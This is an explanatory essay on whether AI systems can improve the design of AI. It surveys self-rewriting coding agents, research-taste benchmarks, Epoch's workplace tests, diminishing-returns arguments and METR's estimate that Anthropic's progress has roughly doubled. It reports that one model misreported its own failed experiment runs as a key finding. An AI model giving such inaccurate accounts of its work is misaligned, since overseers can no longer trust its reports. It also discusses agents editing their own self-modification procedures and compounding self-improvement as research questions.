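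Proof is also a demanding standard. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine will miss some real improvements however long it runs. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss those it cannot prove within those limits. The first limit did not trouble Schmidhuber, who argued that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". But engineers constantly adopt changes because they do well in tests, without being able to prove that they are improvements. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. They replace proof with statistical tests that limit the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help.

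Chalmers said that he lacked the expertise to assess Schmidhuber's case fully, but he was wary because implementation lagged "so far behind the theory", and he wanted evidence that a machine of the required kind could be practical within a century. Researchers who later tried to build one dropped the requirement that it prove its rewrites safe. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls that requirement impractical and describes a system that tests each new version of itself experimentally instead.

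## What AI systems that help design AI show

Aleksander and Chalmers disagree about whether machines can improve the design of AI when nobody has a theory of design. Awret's summary also raises the question of whether each round of improvement would yield less than the last. There was little evidence on either point in 2012, but there is now a good deal. The researchers who gathered it did not set out to test Aleksander's objection. They were building software tools or trying to find out how fast AI is advancing, so their results bear on the objection only indirectly.

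### A program that rewrites its own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built in 2025, improves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with the program around it, which gives the model tools and a way of going about a task. The first agent was deliberately bare, able only to run commands and edit files. The system then repeats a loop:

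1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has a chance.
2. The parent goes through the records of its own attempts at a coding test and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks from the test, and more if it looks strong.
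5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores below its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A good programmer would find the new features sensible, but nobody had told the system to add them. They included better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviews its own work.

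The system used measurement to judge its changes, whereas Schmidhuber's machine uses proof and Aleksander's premises require a theory of design. People supplied the goal, the test, the rules for choosing parents and the language model, which stayed the same throughout. The model was a large contribution because it supplied the ideas for new features. The system improved the tools of a designer that people had already made. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents eventually to rewrite the scripts that train the model too, but left this for later because training costs so much.

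They also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, so improved agents never became designers. The full system did better, which suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving coding agents. This is a small instance of what the proportionality thesis predicts, and Chalmers had no example of it in 2010.

However, the two skills are only loosely related. The builders of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, found that an agent's own test score can poorly predict how good its descendants will be, so their system judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which people had fixed in earlier versions.

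AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applied a similar loop to algorithms. Google's Gemini models proposed changes to a program, automatic tests scored the results, and the best versions became the starting point for further changes. One of its discoveries made a calculation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. The system had made a small improvement to the process that produces its own successors, but people had chosen which calculation to improve and how to score the results.

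### Choosing experiments better than experts do

A loop that tests hundreds of variants can work with mediocre proposals if each trial takes little computing time. Trials in AI research often take a lot, so a designer who chooses trials badly runs out of computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make that choice.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. On each task, a person or a model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI system, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least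 two experts tried each task, without AI help in designing the experiments, and the best of their attempts became the standard for that task.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. It would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the best expert 40 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, so the comparison uses only the other seven.

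This is strong evidence against the premise that people need a theory to give a machine the ability to design. Nobody has a set of rules for choosing good experiments that they could have programmed into Opus 5.5. The model learned the skill in training, as Chalmers supposed a machine might.

The tasks suited the models in one respect, though, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. They count choosing which problem to work on as part of "research taste", but they did not test it. People still framed the problems, as they do in Simon's theory of search. Leading models' efficiency in reaching a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

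### Where nobody can keep score

Models do worse when the task is vaguer. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising lines of research but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

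In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This mistake is especially relevant to design because a researcher who makes it will draw the wrong conclusion from the experiment and may base the next experiment on that conclusion.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, and that they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The standard is demanding. The selection of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Hong and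 colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the earlier test that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try.

Judgements of research ideas that nobody has tried yet are even harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Since there were no outcomes to check against, they used the opinions of ten safety researchers. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a wide gap in quality. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

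The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. The others were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

Part of the gap seems to arise because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told to ignore. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. The labels are also only opinions, so a model that disagrees with them could be right about which project would succeed, though scores close to chance make it unlikely that the models' choices are better than the labels.

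So models beat experts when they can use a score to track their progress, and trail them when there is no score. Measurability probably explains much of the difference, since developers can train a model on anything they can score automatically. But TasteVal also let a model run an experiment, see the result and try again, while in TASTE it had to judge a plan on paper. Human researchers might also do badly if they could never see how their projects turned out.

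Aleksander's objection is still strongest where research directions are hard to test, because a theory of design would help most there. Yet the safety researchers had no such theory and still agreed fairly well after discussion, so experience can apparently provide some of the judgement needed to choose a direction.

### How much harder the next improvement gets

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that machines would run into diminishing returns even if they became good designers. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more effort. Thorstad draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the industry kept doubling the density of computer chips by hiring more researchers, and that a doubling took more than 18 times as many in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

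Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. AI research needs ideas, chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and getting more of one speeds up the research only until another runs short. If experiments take half of a project's time and machines do the rest instantly, the project still takes half as long as before.

A defender of the singularity can accept that ideas get harder to find, because research effort would grow too. Suppose that machines do all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that software twice as good does research twice as fast. If each doubling of software quality takes *k* times as much research as the one before, it takes *k*/2 times as long, because the machines are now twice as fast.

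| Research needed, compared with the last doubling (*k*) | Time needed, compared with the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 2 times | the same |
| 4 times | 2 times |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress speeds up in the top row and slows down in the bottom one. Thorstad's evidence shows that *k* is above 1, but it would have to be above 2 to rule out an explosion under these assumptions. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, so an 18-fold rise in effort is only about 15 per cent more for each doubling. If denser chips had made their designers correspondingly faster, progress in chip design would have accelerated. Bloom and colleagues found much more steeply diminishing returns for the economy as a whole, and whether AI research more closely resembles chip design or the whole economy is an empirical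 question. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025, from records of past progress in software, that the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns once AI automates the research.

The need to run experiments makes the condition stricter. If research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, so that quadrupling the labour alone only doubles the output, then *k* has to be below about 1.4. Better choice of experiments can relax the condition, since a researcher who needs half the computing for a result has in effect twice as many chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into an existing forecasting model, its probability that better research taste alone would set off a self-sustaining rise went from 51 to 88 per cent. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that their tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the recent trend continues.

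### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from one company, Anthropic. Staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

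METR based its public estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

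Progress at twice the old rate implies that AI is making researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, researchers must do four to nine times as much work, because the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in output.

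Cotra then adds, as Thorstad stresses, that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so a constant amount of help from AI would not keep progress at its new rate. The help has to keep growing, and Cotra puts it at perhaps tenfold already. A company can speed up progress for a while by adding staff and chips, and it can get a one-off boost from a good tool. Growth sustains itself only if each improvement in the models adds enough research capacity to produce the next, harder one. One year at double speed is compatible with either a temporary boost or self-sustaining growth, and Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the acceleration compounding.

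Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. People also remain part of the process. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.
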